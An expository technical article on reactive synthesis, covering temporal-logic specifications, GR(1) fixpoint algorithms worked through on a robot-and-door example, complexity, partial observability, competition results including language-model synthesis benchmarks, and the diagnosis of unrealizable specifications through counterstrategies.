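# Treating the environment as an adversary when synthesizing safe controllers for AI agents

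## The controller, its environment and the language of specifications

Reactive synthesis is the automatic construction of a controller from a logical specification. An engineer writes down what the controller must achieve and the assumptions it can rely on about its environment. An algorithm then either builds a controller that meets the specification whatever the environment does, or shows that no such controller exists. The problem dates from work on circuits in the 1950s, and researchers have since applied the methods to device drivers, manufacturing plants and robots.

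The program being synthesized is reactive, meaning that it interacts continuously with its surroundings, as hardware circuits, communication protocols and embedded controllers do. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* contrasts such systems with data-transforming programs, which read an input, produce an output and terminate. A sorting program can be judged by comparing the list it receives with the list it returns. A lift controller never produces a final answer, so it has to be judged on the whole sequence of button presses and movements. The theory treats this sequence as infinite because nobody plans for it to end.

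The controller, also called the system, is the component being built, and it sets the outputs. The environment sets the inputs and includes everything the controller has to respond to but cannot dictate, such as people, other software and physical chance. *Reactive Synthesis* (Piterman, 2022), a set of summer-school lectures, derives from this division the whole approach of choosing outputs so that the inputs do no damage.

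Engineers mostly write controllers by hand, then check them by testing or by model checking, which compares all the behaviors of a model with the specification. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, asked why anyone should verify a program if an algorithm can produce a correct one.

### A robot and a door

A robot patrols across a doorway. It is always in one of three places: outside (O), inside (I), or inside and right beside the door (T). At each time step, the environment opens or closes the door, and then the robot moves or stays where it is. The robot can cross between O and I only when the door is open. It can move between I and T even when the door is closed, but it cannot go directly from T to O. The robot starts outside and must visit both O and I infinitely often. Standing at T does not count as a visit to I.

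The opening assumption is that the door opens infinitely often. The blocking assumption is that whenever the robot is at T, the door is closed in the next step, as if the door swung inwards and the robot were standing in its way. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) uses a similar example, in which a vacuum-cleaning robot must keep visiting every room of an apartment provided that every door keeps opening.

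Six steps of one possible run look like this:

| Step | Door (input) | Robot (output) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | closed | O |
| 1 | open | I |
| 2 | closed | I |
| 3 | closed | T |
| 4 | closed | I |
| 5 | open | O |

Because the robot was at T in step 3, the blocking assumption determined the environment's move in step 4. A trace is an infinite record of this kind, giving the values of all inputs and outputs at each step. A specification determines which traces are acceptable.

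### One strategy for every input sequence

A strategy is a rule that picks the next output from the inputs so far. If x₀, x₁, x₂, … are the inputs and y₀, y₁, y₂, … the outputs, a strategy is a function f with

yₙ = f(x₀, x₁, …, xₙ) for every n.

A specification is realizable when

there is a strategy f such that, for every input sequence, the trace that f produces is acceptable.

Most of the theory depends on the order of "there is" and "for every". Reversing the order gives a weaker test, which requires only that every input sequence have some acceptable output sequence. Piterman gives a specification that passes this test but that no controller can satisfy. It requires the output at time 0 to be on if and only if the input comes on at some time. Every complete input sequence has a correct first output, but at time 0 the controller has received only one input, and the correct output can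 depend on all the later ones. A controller's outputs must be what Piterman calls causal, meaning that they depend only on the inputs received so far.

Another of Piterman's specifications is unrealizable for a different reason. It requires that whenever the input is on, the output is off in that step and comes on in some later one. A controller that outputs the opposite of its input satisfies this as long as the input keeps turning off. But if the input stays on forever, the output can never come on. This one input sequence is enough to make the specification unrealizable, even though a controller can satisfy it on many others.

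Reversing the quantifiers makes the requirement too weak, while requiring a fixed list of actions, drawn up in advance, usually makes it too strong, because a single output sequence must then be right for every input sequence. Occasionally such a sequence exists. Finkbeiner's standard example is an arbiter, a circuit that shares a communication bus between two clients. It must never grant the bus to both at once, and it must eventually answer every request with a grant. A circuit that ignores the requests and alternates between the clients forever satisfies this specification, which allows grants without requests. For the door robot, a plan that schedules a crossing for step 3 is useless if the door is closed in step 3, and no schedule can be safe against every pattern of openings, so the robot needs a rule that refers to the door.

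AI planning has its own version of such rules. De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental LTLf Synthesis*, describe reactive synthesis as essentially a variant of strong planning in nondeterministic domains, where an action can have several outcomes and the plan has to succeed under all of them. They also let the agent move first in each step, as planners do, so an output depends only on inputs from earlier steps. In the door example, the environment moves first, so the robot knows whether the door is open before it moves. Either convention works, but a specification has to fix one, because a task can be realizable under one turn order and not the other.

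### Linear temporal logic

Specifications need a language that can describe order in time. The usual choice is linear temporal logic, or LTL, which adds a few operators to the "and", "or", "not" and "implies" of ordinary propositional logic. Four of them do nearly all the work:

- G p, "always p": p holds now and in every later step. G ¬spill requires that the robot never spill the coffee.
- F p, "eventually p": p holds now or in some later step. F docked requires that the robot reach its charging dock at some point.
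- X p, "next p": p holds in the following step. G(request → X grant) requires a grant one step after each request.
- p U q, "p until q": q holds now or later, and p holds in every step before that. gripping U delivered requires the gripper to hold on until delivery, and also requires that delivery happen.

*Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) defines when a formula is true at a position i of an infinite trace. X p is true at i if p is true at i + 1. The formula p U q is true at i if q is true at some k ≥ i and p is true at every j with i ≤ j < k. "Eventually p", written F p, abbreviates true U p, and "always p", written G p, abbreviates ¬F¬p. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0.

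Operators can be nested, and the most important combination for controllers is GF p. It requires that at every step, p holds then or at some later step, so p must hold infinitely often. The patrol task is GF O ∧ GF I. Without the G, the formula would be F O ∧ F I, and a single visit to each side would be enough to satisfy it.

Many tasks end, and for these LTLf interprets the same syntax over finite traces. At the last step of a finite trace, X p is false whatever p is, because there is no next step, so a request at that step violates G(request → X grant). De Giacomo and colleagues include a "weak next" operator for such cases, which is true at the last step. The meaning of GF p changes more drastically. At the last step "eventually p" can only mean "p now", so over finite traces GF p requires only that p hold at the end. The patrol task GF O ∧ GF I therefore requires the robot to be in two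 places at once at the end. A single trip out and back is F(O ∧ F I), which makes sense over both finite and infinite traces. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, by De Giacomo and Vardi, showed that LTLf is less expressive than it appears at first sight, and proposed a richer logic, LDLf, that requires essentially no extra computation.

A strategy wins an LTLf goal if every run it produces has a finite prefix that satisfies the formula. The agent may stop at the end of that prefix.

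### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that something bad never happens in a trace. If a trace violates the property, the violation becomes final at some step, so every trace that is identical up to that step also violates it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, or keeps happening. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues define it as a property for which every finite beginning of a trace has some continuation that satisfies the property.

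The blocking assumption is a safety property. If the robot is at T in step 3 and the door is open in step 4, the assumption has failed in step 4, and nothing that happens later can repair it. The opening assumption is a liveness property. The door can stay closed for a million steps without violating it, because it may still open in the next step and open again and again after that. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) points out that an observer who has waited in vain for an event may just not have waited long enough. A controller can therefore detect at runtime that a safety assumption has been violated, but it cannot detect from any finite observation that a liveness assumption has.

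Some formulas, such as the until formula for the gripper, combine a safety part (do not let go before delivery) with a liveness part (deliver).

### Assumptions that imply guarantees

Very few interesting controllers can work in a completely arbitrary environment. In Pnueli's version of the arbiter, for example, the arbiter may withdraw a grant only after the client has dropped its request. Pnueli ran a synthesis algorithm on the requirement that both clients get service, and the algorithm found it unrealizable because a client that never releases the bus shuts out the other forever. Adding the assumption that clients eventually release the bus solves this problem.

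Specifications for systems that interact with an environment therefore usually come in two parts, assumptions about the environment and guarantees by the controller, which an implication joins:

assumptions → guarantees.

If all the assumptions hold, all the guarantees must hold. Only one combination counts as failure, namely a trace on which the assumptions hold and some guarantee does not. For the robot, with "open" standing for an open door, the implication reads

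GF open ∧ G(T → X ¬open) → GF O ∧ GF I,

together with the rules of movement, which are safety properties: the robot changes between O and I only in a step in which the door is open, and it never passes directly between O and T. Assumptions and guarantees of the GF form, with safety properties alongside, make up the fragment of LTL called GR(1), on which much of the practical work relies because its synthesis problem is far cheaper than that of full LTL.

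The strategy "cross if the door is open, otherwise stay" realizes this specification. The robot changes sides each time the door opens, so if the door opens infinitely often, the robot visits both sides infinitely often. If the door eventually closes for good, the opening assumption is false, so the implication is true even though the robot is stuck. Without the opening assumption, the specification would be unrealizable, because no strategy can succeed if the environment never opens the door.

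That argument did not use the blocking assumption. The assumption matters because it makes the door's behavior depend on where the robot stands. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on synthesized robot supervisors, warns that when an assumption depends on the controller's choices, the controller can win by preventing the environment from meeting it.

### From Church to Pnueli and Rosner

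The logician Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem for digital circuits: given a logical formula relating inputs to outputs, find a circuit that satisfies it for every possible input, or determine that none exists. Histories of the field date this from 1957 to 1965. Friedman (1963), reviewing *Application of recursive arithmetic to the problem of circuit synthesis*, lists the paper among the talks at a 1957 summer institute at Cornell, in a volume whose second edition appeared in 1960.

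Solutions came in 1969. J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber recast the problem as an infinite game. In each round, one player picks the inputs and then the other picks the outputs. The output player wins if the resulting trace satisfies the formula. They proved that an algorithm can decide who wins and that the winner needs only finite memory, so a winning strategy for the output player can be built. Michael Rabin solved the problem differently, treating a strategy as an infinite tree that branches on the possible inputs and is labeled with the chosen outputs. Both methods started from a logic so expressive that the computations were infeasible in practice.

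Pnueli introduced LTL for reasoning about programs in 1977, and in the early 1980s several researchers tried to synthesize programs from temporal logic. They checked whether the specification was satisfiable, that is, whether any acceptable trace exists, and extracted a program from a satisfying model. This required only that some inputs and outputs satisfy the specification, not that a strategy satisfy it for every input sequence. Pnueli later concluded that such programs are acceptable only where the environment cooperates fully. In the door robot example, GF O ∧ GF I is satisfiable without any assumption, because some trace in which the door is open at every step satisfies it.

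Church's formulation already required the circuit to work for every input, so this was a step backwards. Pnueli credits Roni Rosner with insisting, in 1988, that realizability must mean satisfying the specification against all environments, including adversarial ones. Pnueli and Rosner's 1989 paper made this the definition of LTL synthesis. It also showed that the problem takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, which discouraged many people from working on it for years.

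### The environment as adversary

A strategy f beats every adversary exactly when it satisfies the specification for every input sequence. If some sequence makes f violate the specification, an imaginary opponent can supply it and win, and if no such sequence exists, no opponent can win. The terms "player" and "opponent" can mislead, because treating the environment as an adversary does not assume that it wants to cause harm, or wants anything at all. Krishna and colleagues call the adversary a natural artifact of asking for a strategy that wins against every possible environment strategy, and an abstraction for unknown behavior.

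In *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis*, Brenguier, Clemente and colleagues (2015) say that a fully antagonistic environment is usually a "bold abstraction" of reality, since real environments have their own goals, which rarely consist in making the controller fail. They grant that the abstraction is simple and sound. A strategy that wins against an antagonistic environment also wins against one with a different objective, because the strategy already handles anything that environment might do.

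Quantifying over all behaviors also ignores how likely they are. Suppose a fair coin decides at each step whether the door is open. The door then opens infinitely often with probability one, but the behavior in which it stays closed forever still counts. Unless the specification assumes that the door opens infinitely often, that single behavior makes the patrol task unrealizable. Assumptions add knowledge about the environment, probabilistic or otherwise, by reducing the set of behaviors the controller must handle.

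The remaining environment behaviors can still be strange. In the apartment example of Krishna and colleagues, every door may open infinitely often, but only while the robot is far away, and close whenever the robot tries to pass. The assumption permits this even though no real door behaves that way. The patrolling robot avoids this problem because the turn order lets it wait at the doorway and cross in the same step in which the door opens.

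## How a controller that always wins is computed

A formula is realizable if a single strategy satisfies it against every possible input sequence. There are infinitely many such sequences, each infinitely long, so no algorithm can decide this by trying them all. The standard method reduces the question to a finite problem. It translates the formula into an automaton, turns the automaton into a game on a finite graph, computes the winning region (the states from which the controller can win), and extracts a finite-state controller from that region.

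### From formula to automaton

An automaton reads a trace one step at a time, and its only memory is which of finitely many states it is in. For the requirement that every request eventually gets a grant, G(request → F grant), Finkbeiner gives an automaton with two states, here called "clear" and "pending". A request without a grant in the same step moves the automaton from clear to pending, and a grant moves it back. A trace satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton is in the clear state infinitely often. This is a Büchi condition, which accepts a trace if the automaton visits a marked set of states infinitely often.

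For an arbitrary LTL formula of length n, the usual translation gives a Büchi automaton with up to 2^O(n) states, roughly one for each set of subformulas that might hold from the current step on. This automaton is nondeterministic, so in some states it has several possible moves for the same step of the trace. It accepts the trace if at least one series of moves meets the Büchi condition. Picking the right move can require knowledge of the future. This is not a problem when the whole trace is available, but in a game the rest of the trace depends on choices not yet made, so the automaton generally can't be used directly.

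Piterman gives an example of this that also works for doors. A door starts open, and the environment may close it at most once, at any time, for a single step. On every possible trace the door eventually stays open for good. The usual automaton for "eventually always open" accepts by jumping, at some step, into a state that requires the door to stay open from then on. If the controller has to choose when to jump during play, the environment can wait for the jump and then close the door, and if the controller never jumps, the automaton never accepts. The controller would therefore lose the game even though every trace satisfies the specification.

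The automaton therefore has to be deterministic, with exactly one move for each state and each combination of inputs and outputs. Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every LTL formula, so the deterministic version uses a parity condition. Each state carries a number, and the automaton accepts if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even. Piterman's bound on the size of the deterministic automaton is on the order of (m!)² states, where m is the number of states in the nondeterministic automaton it is built from. Since m may already be exponential in the length of the formula, the deterministic automaton can be doubly exponential in that length.

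### From automaton to game

The states of the deterministic automaton become the positions of the game. Each round of inputs and outputs determines the automaton's next state, and the controller wins if the automaton accepts the resulting infinite run. In a parity game, the winning player can always win with a rule that depends only on the current position, so the automaton's state is all the memory the controller needs.

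In the door example, the graph follows directly from the movement rules. A game state records where the robot is and whether the door is open, so there are six: O-open, O-closed, I-open, I-closed, T-open and T-closed. From each state, the environment chooses whether the door is open or closed in the next step, and then the robot stays or makes any move the rules allow. The blocking assumption is not used yet.

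### Working backwards from the goal

Every algorithm in this family repeats one operation, the controllable predecessor. For a set W of states,

cpre(W) = the set of states from which, for every input the environment may choose, the controller has an allowed output that leads into W.

Here "for every input" comes before the choice of output, because a strategy may use the input that has just arrived.

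A safety requirement might be that the robot must never be inside, at I or T, while the door is open. Four states satisfy this now: O-open, O-closed, I-closed and T-closed. The algorithm keeps only those that also belong to cpre of the set. It removes T-closed because the environment can open the door, and the robot can then only stay at T or move to I, both of which break the rule. It keeps I-closed because the robot can cross to O in the same step in which the door opens. A second round removes nothing, so O-open, O-closed and I-closed form the winning region. In general, the algorithm for safety starts with W as the set of states that are safe now and replaces W by W ∩ cpre(W) until nothing changes.

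For reachability, the algorithm works in the opposite direction. It starts with W as the set of goal states and replaces W by W ∪ cpre(W) until nothing changes. If the goal is to reach I, it starts with I-open and I-closed, then adds both T states, because the robot can step from them to I whatever the door does. It never adds the two O states, because the environment can keep the door closed. The number of the round in which a state is added is an upper bound on the number of steps the robot needs from there.

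Both computations must stop because the graph is finite and the set of states in each one either only shrinks or only grows. The environment can win from every state where the controller cannot, and the corresponding computation for the environment produces its counterstrategy.

Computing a controller that visits a goal infinitely often requires both kinds of reasoning, one nested inside the other. The outer computation keeps a shrinking set Z of states that may still be winning. The inner computation grows the set of states from which the controller can reach a goal state and then step from there back into Z. The patrol task has two goals, so each round runs the inner computation once per goal.

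Without assumptions about the environment, the winning region becomes empty almost at once. Z starts as all six states. For goal O, the inner computation begins with O-open and O-closed. It cannot add any states, because a closed door stops the robot from reaching O from I or T, so Z shrinks to the two O states. For goal I, the algorithm then searches for I states from which the robot can force its way back into Z in the next step. Neither I state qualifies, because a closed door can block the robot, so Z becomes empty.

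### GR(1): three nested fixpoints

The robot needs to be able to rely on the door opening. GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity (1), builds such assumptions into the winning condition, which has the form

(GF A₁ ∧ … ∧ GF Aₘ) → (GF G₁ ∧ … ∧ GF Gₙ),

where each Aᵢ and each Gⱼ describes a single state, without temporal operators. A specification also contains initial conditions and safety rules, which limit the moves of each player and so determine the game graph. A safety rule for the environment may mention the current state and the next input. A rule for the controller may mention the next output as well. This way of putting the safety rules into the graph demands slightly more of the controller than the plain implication from assumptions to guarantees does.

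An engineer can rewrite some other requirements to fit this form. For the request-and-grant requirement, the engineer adds a variable that is true while a request is pending, writes safety rules that keep it up to date, and requires that it be false infinitely often. This variable is the two-state automaton from above, written by hand. Much of the saving in GR(1) comes from this manual step. Bloem and colleagues explain that their method avoids the blow-up of the LTL translation because the user supplies deterministic automata directly. According to *Spectra* (2019), which presents a specification language for GR(1) synthesis, the fragment covers most of a well-known catalog of specification patterns. But GR(1) cannot directly express an assumption such as "if the robot tries the door infinitely often, the door opens infinitely often", which is itself an implication between two GF formulas.

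The winning region of a GR(1) game is

νZ. ⋂ⱼ μY. ⋃ᵢ νX. [ (Gⱼ ∩ cpre(Z)) ∪ cpre(Y) ∪ (¬Aᵢ ∩ cpre(X)) ].

The algorithm evaluates ν by starting from all states and shrinking the set, and μ by starting from the empty set and growing it, in each case until the set stops changing. The symbol ⋂ⱼ keeps only the states that work for every goal, and ⋃ᵢ collects the states that work for at least one assumption.

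X, the innermost set, allows for waiting. It contains states from which the controller can either make progress or stay forever in states where Aᵢ is false. Staying there forever is acceptable because the assumption GF Aᵢ then fails, so the controller no longer has to reach any goal. Y tracks progress towards the current goal. It starts empty, and each state added depends only on states added earlier, so the controller cannot go round in circles while Aᵢ keeps coming true. Z, the outermost set, ensures that after reaching one goal the controller can still reach the next.

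The patrol has one assumption, A = "the door is open", and two goals, O and I. For goal O, let Z equal all six states. Y is empty in the first round, so a state can join only if the robot is already at O or can wait in X. I-closed joins because the robot can wait there until the door opens and then cross, or wait forever if the door stays closed. T-closed does not join, because when the door opens the robot can get only as far as I. In the second round, I-open joins because the robot can reach O-open or I-closed in the next step, depending on the door. T-closed also joins, because it is now acceptable for the robot to be at I when the door opens. T-open joins in the third round.

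| Game state | Round in which it joins Y for goal O | Round in which it joins Y for goal I |
|---|---|---|
| O-open | 1 | 2 |
| O-closed | 1 | 1 |
| I-open | 2 | 1 |
| I-closed | 1 | 1 |
| T-open | 3 | 2 |
| T-closed | 2 | 1 |

All six states join for both goals, so Z does not shrink and the winning region is the whole game. For a state that is not yet at the goal, the round number bounds how many steps with an open door can occur until the robot arrives, counting the present step and the arrival. From T-open, for example, the door may be open now, again as the robot moves to I, and a third time as it crosses to O. There is no such bound on steps with a closed door.

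Adding the blocking assumption takes moves away from the environment and none from the robot, so all six states remain winning.

### From winning region to controller

If the algorithm stores the round numbers, they also determine the controller's strategy. The controller remembers which goal it is pursuing. It moves from each state to one in a lower round, but may stay in the same round while it waits for an assumption to hold. When it reaches the goal, it switches to the next one and repeats the process.

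Suppose the robot is at I-closed and pursuing O. If the door opens, the robot must cross, because crossing leads to O-open, which is in round 1, while staying would lead to I-open, which is in round 2. If the door stays closed, the robot waits at I. In the step right after an arrival, the construction allows any move that stays in the winning region, which in this example is any legal move, so two correct tools can return different controllers for the same specification. The finished controller needs at most one state for each pair of game state and goal, plus an initial state, for a maximum of 13 states in the door example.

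When the robot is at T-closed and pursuing O, it is permitted to stay at T while the door remains closed, even forever. This looks odd, but it is harmless as long as the robot cannot influence the door.

### What it costs, and in what units

In the worst case, LTL synthesis is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. At n = 10, a bound of 2^(2^n) is a 309-digit number. LTLf synthesis has the same worst case for a slightly different reason. LTLf is interpreted over finite traces, so an ordinary deterministic finite automaton is enough, and the controller only has to reach an accepting state, which is a reachability game. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis*, note that solving this game takes time linear in the size of the automaton. But the automaton can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula, so building it is the bottleneck.

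The complexity of GR(1) is harder to determine from the literature because papers call it both polynomial and exponential. Bloem and colleagues' algorithm needs O(mn|Σ|²) symbolic steps, where m is the number of assumptions, n the number of goals and |Σ| the number of states. A symbolic step applies cpre to a whole set of states at once. A direct implementation would need a number of steps cubic in |Σ|, which the algorithm reduces to quadratic by starting each inner computation from earlier results. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) adds that these steps do not take constant time, so the number of steps alone does not give the running time.

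However, engineers usually describe a system by its variables instead of listing its states. With v Boolean variables there are 2^v states, as *Performance Heuristics for GR(1) Synthesis and Related Algorithms* (2017) points out. The door example needs two variables for the robot's position and one for the door, and uses six of the eight combinations. Thirty variables give about a billion states. The algorithm, which is quadratic in the number of states, is therefore exponential in the number of variables.

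Comparisons of GR(1) with LTL sometimes use a different measure of size for each. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026), for instance, gives the complexity of LTL synthesis as doubly exponential in the size of the formula, and that of GR(1) synthesis as polynomial in the size of the game structure. Both statements are correct, but when both are measured by formula size, the difference is between doubly and singly exponential, which is still enormous. Bloem and colleagues describe their GR(1) method as exponential in the size of the formula and polynomial in the size of the resulting controller. Finkbeiner says that people call such algorithms "polynomial-time" even though the game is typically at least exponential in the size of its logical description.

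Tools handle the exponential number of states by never listing them individually. They store sets of states as binary decision diagrams, compact graphs that represent Boolean functions, and compute cpre on the diagrams. Finkbeiner reports that this usually works much better than listing states, although the diagrams perform badly on some structures. The main demonstration of GR(1) was an arbiter for the AMBA AHB bus, an industrial standard for communication between parts of a chip. The first specification had four assumptions and eleven guarantees, and in 2007 Bloem's group could synthesize an arbiter for up to three bus masters (components that can start a transfer). Later work handled all sixteen masters that the standard allows.

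For full LTL, bounded synthesis avoids the deterministic automaton. It searches for a controller with at most k states and raises k if there is none. Piterman describes one way to encode this search for a constraint solver. The unknowns are the controller's transitions, its outputs, and a table of numbers that serves as a proof of correctness. The table has an entry for each pair of a controller state and a state of the automaton for the negated specification. Along every transition the number may not rise, and it must fall whenever the automaton is in a marked state. Since the numbers cannot fall forever, no run of the controller visits marked states infinitely often, so none violates the specification. The worst case is as bad as before, but realizable specifications often have fairly small controllers.

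### When the controller cannot see everything

So far the controller has seen every input, but in practice a sensor may be missing or too noisy to use. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (Alon, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) splits the inputs into observable and unobservable ones. The controller's outputs may depend only on the observable inputs, but the specification must hold for every sequence of unobservable ones. Because the controller cannot tell which sequence occurred, it must also stop at a step where the specification is satisfied for all of them.

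A door robot that cannot see the door can only follow a fixed schedule, which fails if the door is closed at a scheduled crossing, even if it is often open at other times. In other cases, partial observation may only delay success. Alon and colleagues give a formula with an observable input i, an unobservable input u and an output o. If u is true in the last step, o must equal i at some point, and if u is false in the last step, o or i must be true at some point. A controller that sees both inputs can finish in one step. One that cannot see u may need two steps, because it must satisfy both conditions before it stops.

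The standard solution replaces each state of the automaton with a belief state, the set of all automaton states compatible with what the controller has observed so far. A belief state is accepting only if every state in it is accepting. The controller then plays the usual reachability game on belief states. Partial observation does not raise the worst-case complexity, since the problem is complete for doubly exponential time either way. But tools that build the whole belief automaton before solving the game often construct belief states that do not affect the answer.

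On-the-fly methods avoid much of this work by building the automaton while they solve the game. They use formula progression, which rewrites a formula after each step into whatever remains to be satisfied. For example, once a robot with the round-trip goal F(O ∧ F I) has been at O, only F I remains. Each remaining formula is a state of the automaton. The search starts from the original formula, generates successors as needed, and stops once it has determined which player wins from the start. Alon and colleagues extend this to partial observation by quantifying over the unobservable inputs during each rewriting step. Their tool clearly outperformed earlier tools for partial observation.

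Building the complete automaton first also has an advantage, because a tool can then shrink it to its smallest equivalent. Li and colleagues found that neither approach is always better, and their tool Cosy combines them. Many specifications are long conjunctions of short requirements. Cosy solves the game for each requirement separately and stops if one is unrealizable, since the conjunction is then unrealizable too. Otherwise it merges each game's losing states into one, minimizes what remains, and combines the results. Cosy solved a notable number of cases that other tools could not, although in the worst case it still has to combine everything.

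### Tools, competitions and language models

Developers of synthesis tools have compared them since 2014 in the Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP), which began with roughly 500 benchmark problems. *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* (2024), a report on the 2018–2021 editions, ranks tools by how many problems they solve and by the size of their solutions, since a correct circuit with thousands of needless gates is of little use. The 2025 LTL track had 1,586 specifications, with a limit of 60 minutes and 160 GB of memory for each. The winner, ltlsynt, which uses the automata and games described above, solved 1,297. SemML, which adds machine learning to guide its search, solved 1,295. The top-ranked tool for LTLf was ltlfsynt, an on-the-fly solver that Alon and colleagues later extended to partial observation.

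A language model can also write a controller, which a model checker can then check for correctness. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) compared this approach with ltlsynt on the 433 SYNTCOMP benchmarks marked as realizable. They gave ltlsynt ten minutes per problem. GPT-5 got one attempt per problem, at medium reasoning effort, with at most 16,384 output tokens and ten minutes for writing and checking together. They limited it to one attempt because it runs on far more powerful hardware. A smaller open model, Qwen-2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, could try repeatedly for ten minutes, but they did not tell it what was wrong with its earlier attempts.

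| Method | Solved, of 433 |
|---|---|
| ltlsynt | 396 |
| GPT-5, SMV format | 229 |
| GPT-5, AIGER format | 150 |
| Qwen, SMV format | 50 |
| Qwen, AIGER format | 4 |

The output format mattered a lot. AIGER describes a circuit gate by gate, while SMV, the model checker's input language, is closer to a program. Of GPT-5's 204 failures in SMV, 72 came from running out of tokens, 51 from syntax errors and 40 from controllers that violated the specification. In the other 41 cases the model checker ran out of time, so some of those controllers may have been correct. The checker also timed out on 42 of ltlsynt's solutions, but Egolf and colleagues still count them as solved because the algorithm guarantees correctness. If only machine-checked solutions count, ltlsynt solved 354 problems and GPT-5 solved 229 in SMV. ltlsynt was also much faster, averaging under five seconds per solved problem against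 107 for GPT-5 in SMV.

Newer models have reversed this ranking. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on all 1,586 benchmarks, including the unrealizable ones. The model had to write, in the standard hardware design language Verilog, either a controller or an environment strategy proving that no controller exists. If the model checker found an error, the model received a trace showing it and could try again, up to twice.

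| Method | First attempt | After one correction | After two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |
| ltlsynt | 1,297 | – | – |
| SemML | 1,295 | – | – |

GPT-5.5 beat both symbolic tools on its first attempt, so feedback alone cannot explain the difference from Egolf and colleagues' result. Schmitt and colleagues also point to the Verilog format, the inclusion of unrealizable specifications and the larger reasoning budget. The reasoning budget clearly matters, since GPT-5.5 solved only 123 problems with reasoning switched off. Schmitt and colleagues' results table lists GPT-5 as solving 229 of 1,586 problems, but Egolf and colleagues tried it on only 433, so the table makes it look far worse than it was. Neither comparison gave the language models and the symbolic tools equal computing power, which Egolf and colleagues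 consider impossible to arrange.

Any controller that the model checker accepts satisfies the specification against every input sequence, just like one from ltlsynt. But if a language model finds neither a controller nor an environment strategy, it remains unknown whether a winning controller exists, whereas the fixpoint computation always reaches an answer if it has enough time and memory.

Language models can also attempt undecidable problems, which no algorithm can solve in every case. One such problem is writing a single controller template that works for any number of clients. Both models found templates for 35 of 57 problems of this kind, and Gemini reached 38 with feedback, but the model checker could test only particular numbers of clients, so the templates are not proven correct for other numbers. Schmitt and colleagues also had the models work from plain English descriptions of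 the 57 problems, with a fixed number of clients for each. Gemini produced correct circuits for 31 of them, while the best symbolic tools, working from the formal specifications, solved 19.

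## Diagnosing a specification that no controller can meet

Synthesis often ends without a controller. *Natural Synthesis* reports that the records of the 2025 synthesis competition mark 419 of its 1,586 specifications as unrealizable and 458 as realizable, and leave the rest open. In *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications*, Maoz and Shalom worked with 227 specifications that undergraduates had written for Lego robots, and 40 of them were unrealizable. An engineer can debug a faulty program by running it, but an unrealizable specification yields no controller to run, so researchers have developed other ways to find the fault.

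### Satisfiable but unrealizable

A specification may be contradictory, meaning that no trace satisfies it. Adding G ¬I to the patrol task would make it contradictory, because GF I requires visits to I. The patrol task without assumptions is not contradictory, since the robot can succeed if the door is always open. But the environment can keep the door closed from the start, and then the robot never leaves O. Keeping the door closed is a complete counterstrategy, which proves that no controller exists.

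*Explaining Impossible High-Level Robot Behaviors*, by Raman and Kress-Gazit, uses a similar example. A robot that must patrol a map whose parts are not connected has a contradictory task. If the parts are connected but the environment can separate them by closing a door, the task is unrealizable but not contradictory. (The paper reserves "unrealizable" for this second case, though the term more commonly covers contradictory specifications too.) The difference matters for debugging because methods that look for contradictions find nothing wrong with a specification that some trace satisfies. *Debugging Formal Specifications Using Simple Counterstrategies*, by Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem (2009), tests a tool on 17 unrealizable hardware specifications, all of which were satisfiable.

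A counterstrategy has to satisfy the assumptions while making some guarantee fail. Once the patrol specification assumes that the door opens infinitely often, keeping it closed forever is no longer a counterstrategy. But if the robot is slow and can cross only when the door has been open for two steps in a row, the environment can open the door every other step. The door then opens infinitely often, but the robot never gets inside. It never reaches T either, so the blocking assumption also holds.

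### Where a counterstrategy comes from

The computation that fails to find a controller also yields the environment's moves. When a state is not in cpre(W), the environment has an input after which every allowed output leads outside W, and that input is a good move for it. For example, in the safety game where the robot must never be inside while the door is open, the environment's counterstrategy is to open the door at T-closed.

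The same reasoning works for nested computations. As the set of states that may be winning for the controller shrinks, the set that is winning for the environment grows, until every state is winning for one player or the other. Games with this property are called determined. Büchi and Landweber's theorem implies that the game for every LTL specification is determined as long as the controller sees every input, so every unrealizable specification has a counterstrategy.

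Without full observation, a task can be unrealizable even though no single environment strategy defeats every controller. Suppose the robot cannot see the door, which is assumed to open infinitely often. Every fixed schedule of crossings fails for some pattern of openings, so the task is unrealizable. But every fixed rule for the door also fails against some schedule that happens to cross when the rule opens the door, so neither player has a winning strategy.

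For GR(1), Könighofer and colleagues gave the first method for extracting a counterstrategy. The environment has to make every assumption come true infinitely often and, from some point on, keep the controller away from one of its goals. It therefore remembers which assumption to fulfill next and which goal to block. The algorithm builds the environment's winning region in layers. As long as the game stays in one layer, the environment can block its chosen goal. The controller may sometimes reach that goal, but only by letting the environment force the game into a lower layer. The game never moves back up and there are finitely many layers, so it eventually stays in one, where the controller never reaches the blocked goal.

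Without assumptions, the door example has only one layer. The environment keeps the door closed, which blocks I from the O states and O from the I and T states.

### Playing against the environment

An engineer who writes an unrealizable specification usually has some controller in mind. Könighofer and colleagues let the engineer test that idea in a game. The tool plays the environment by following the counterstrategy, and the engineer chooses the controller's outputs. The engineer always loses, but can see which requirement made the idea fail. The tool also displays the goal that its moves are currently meant to block.

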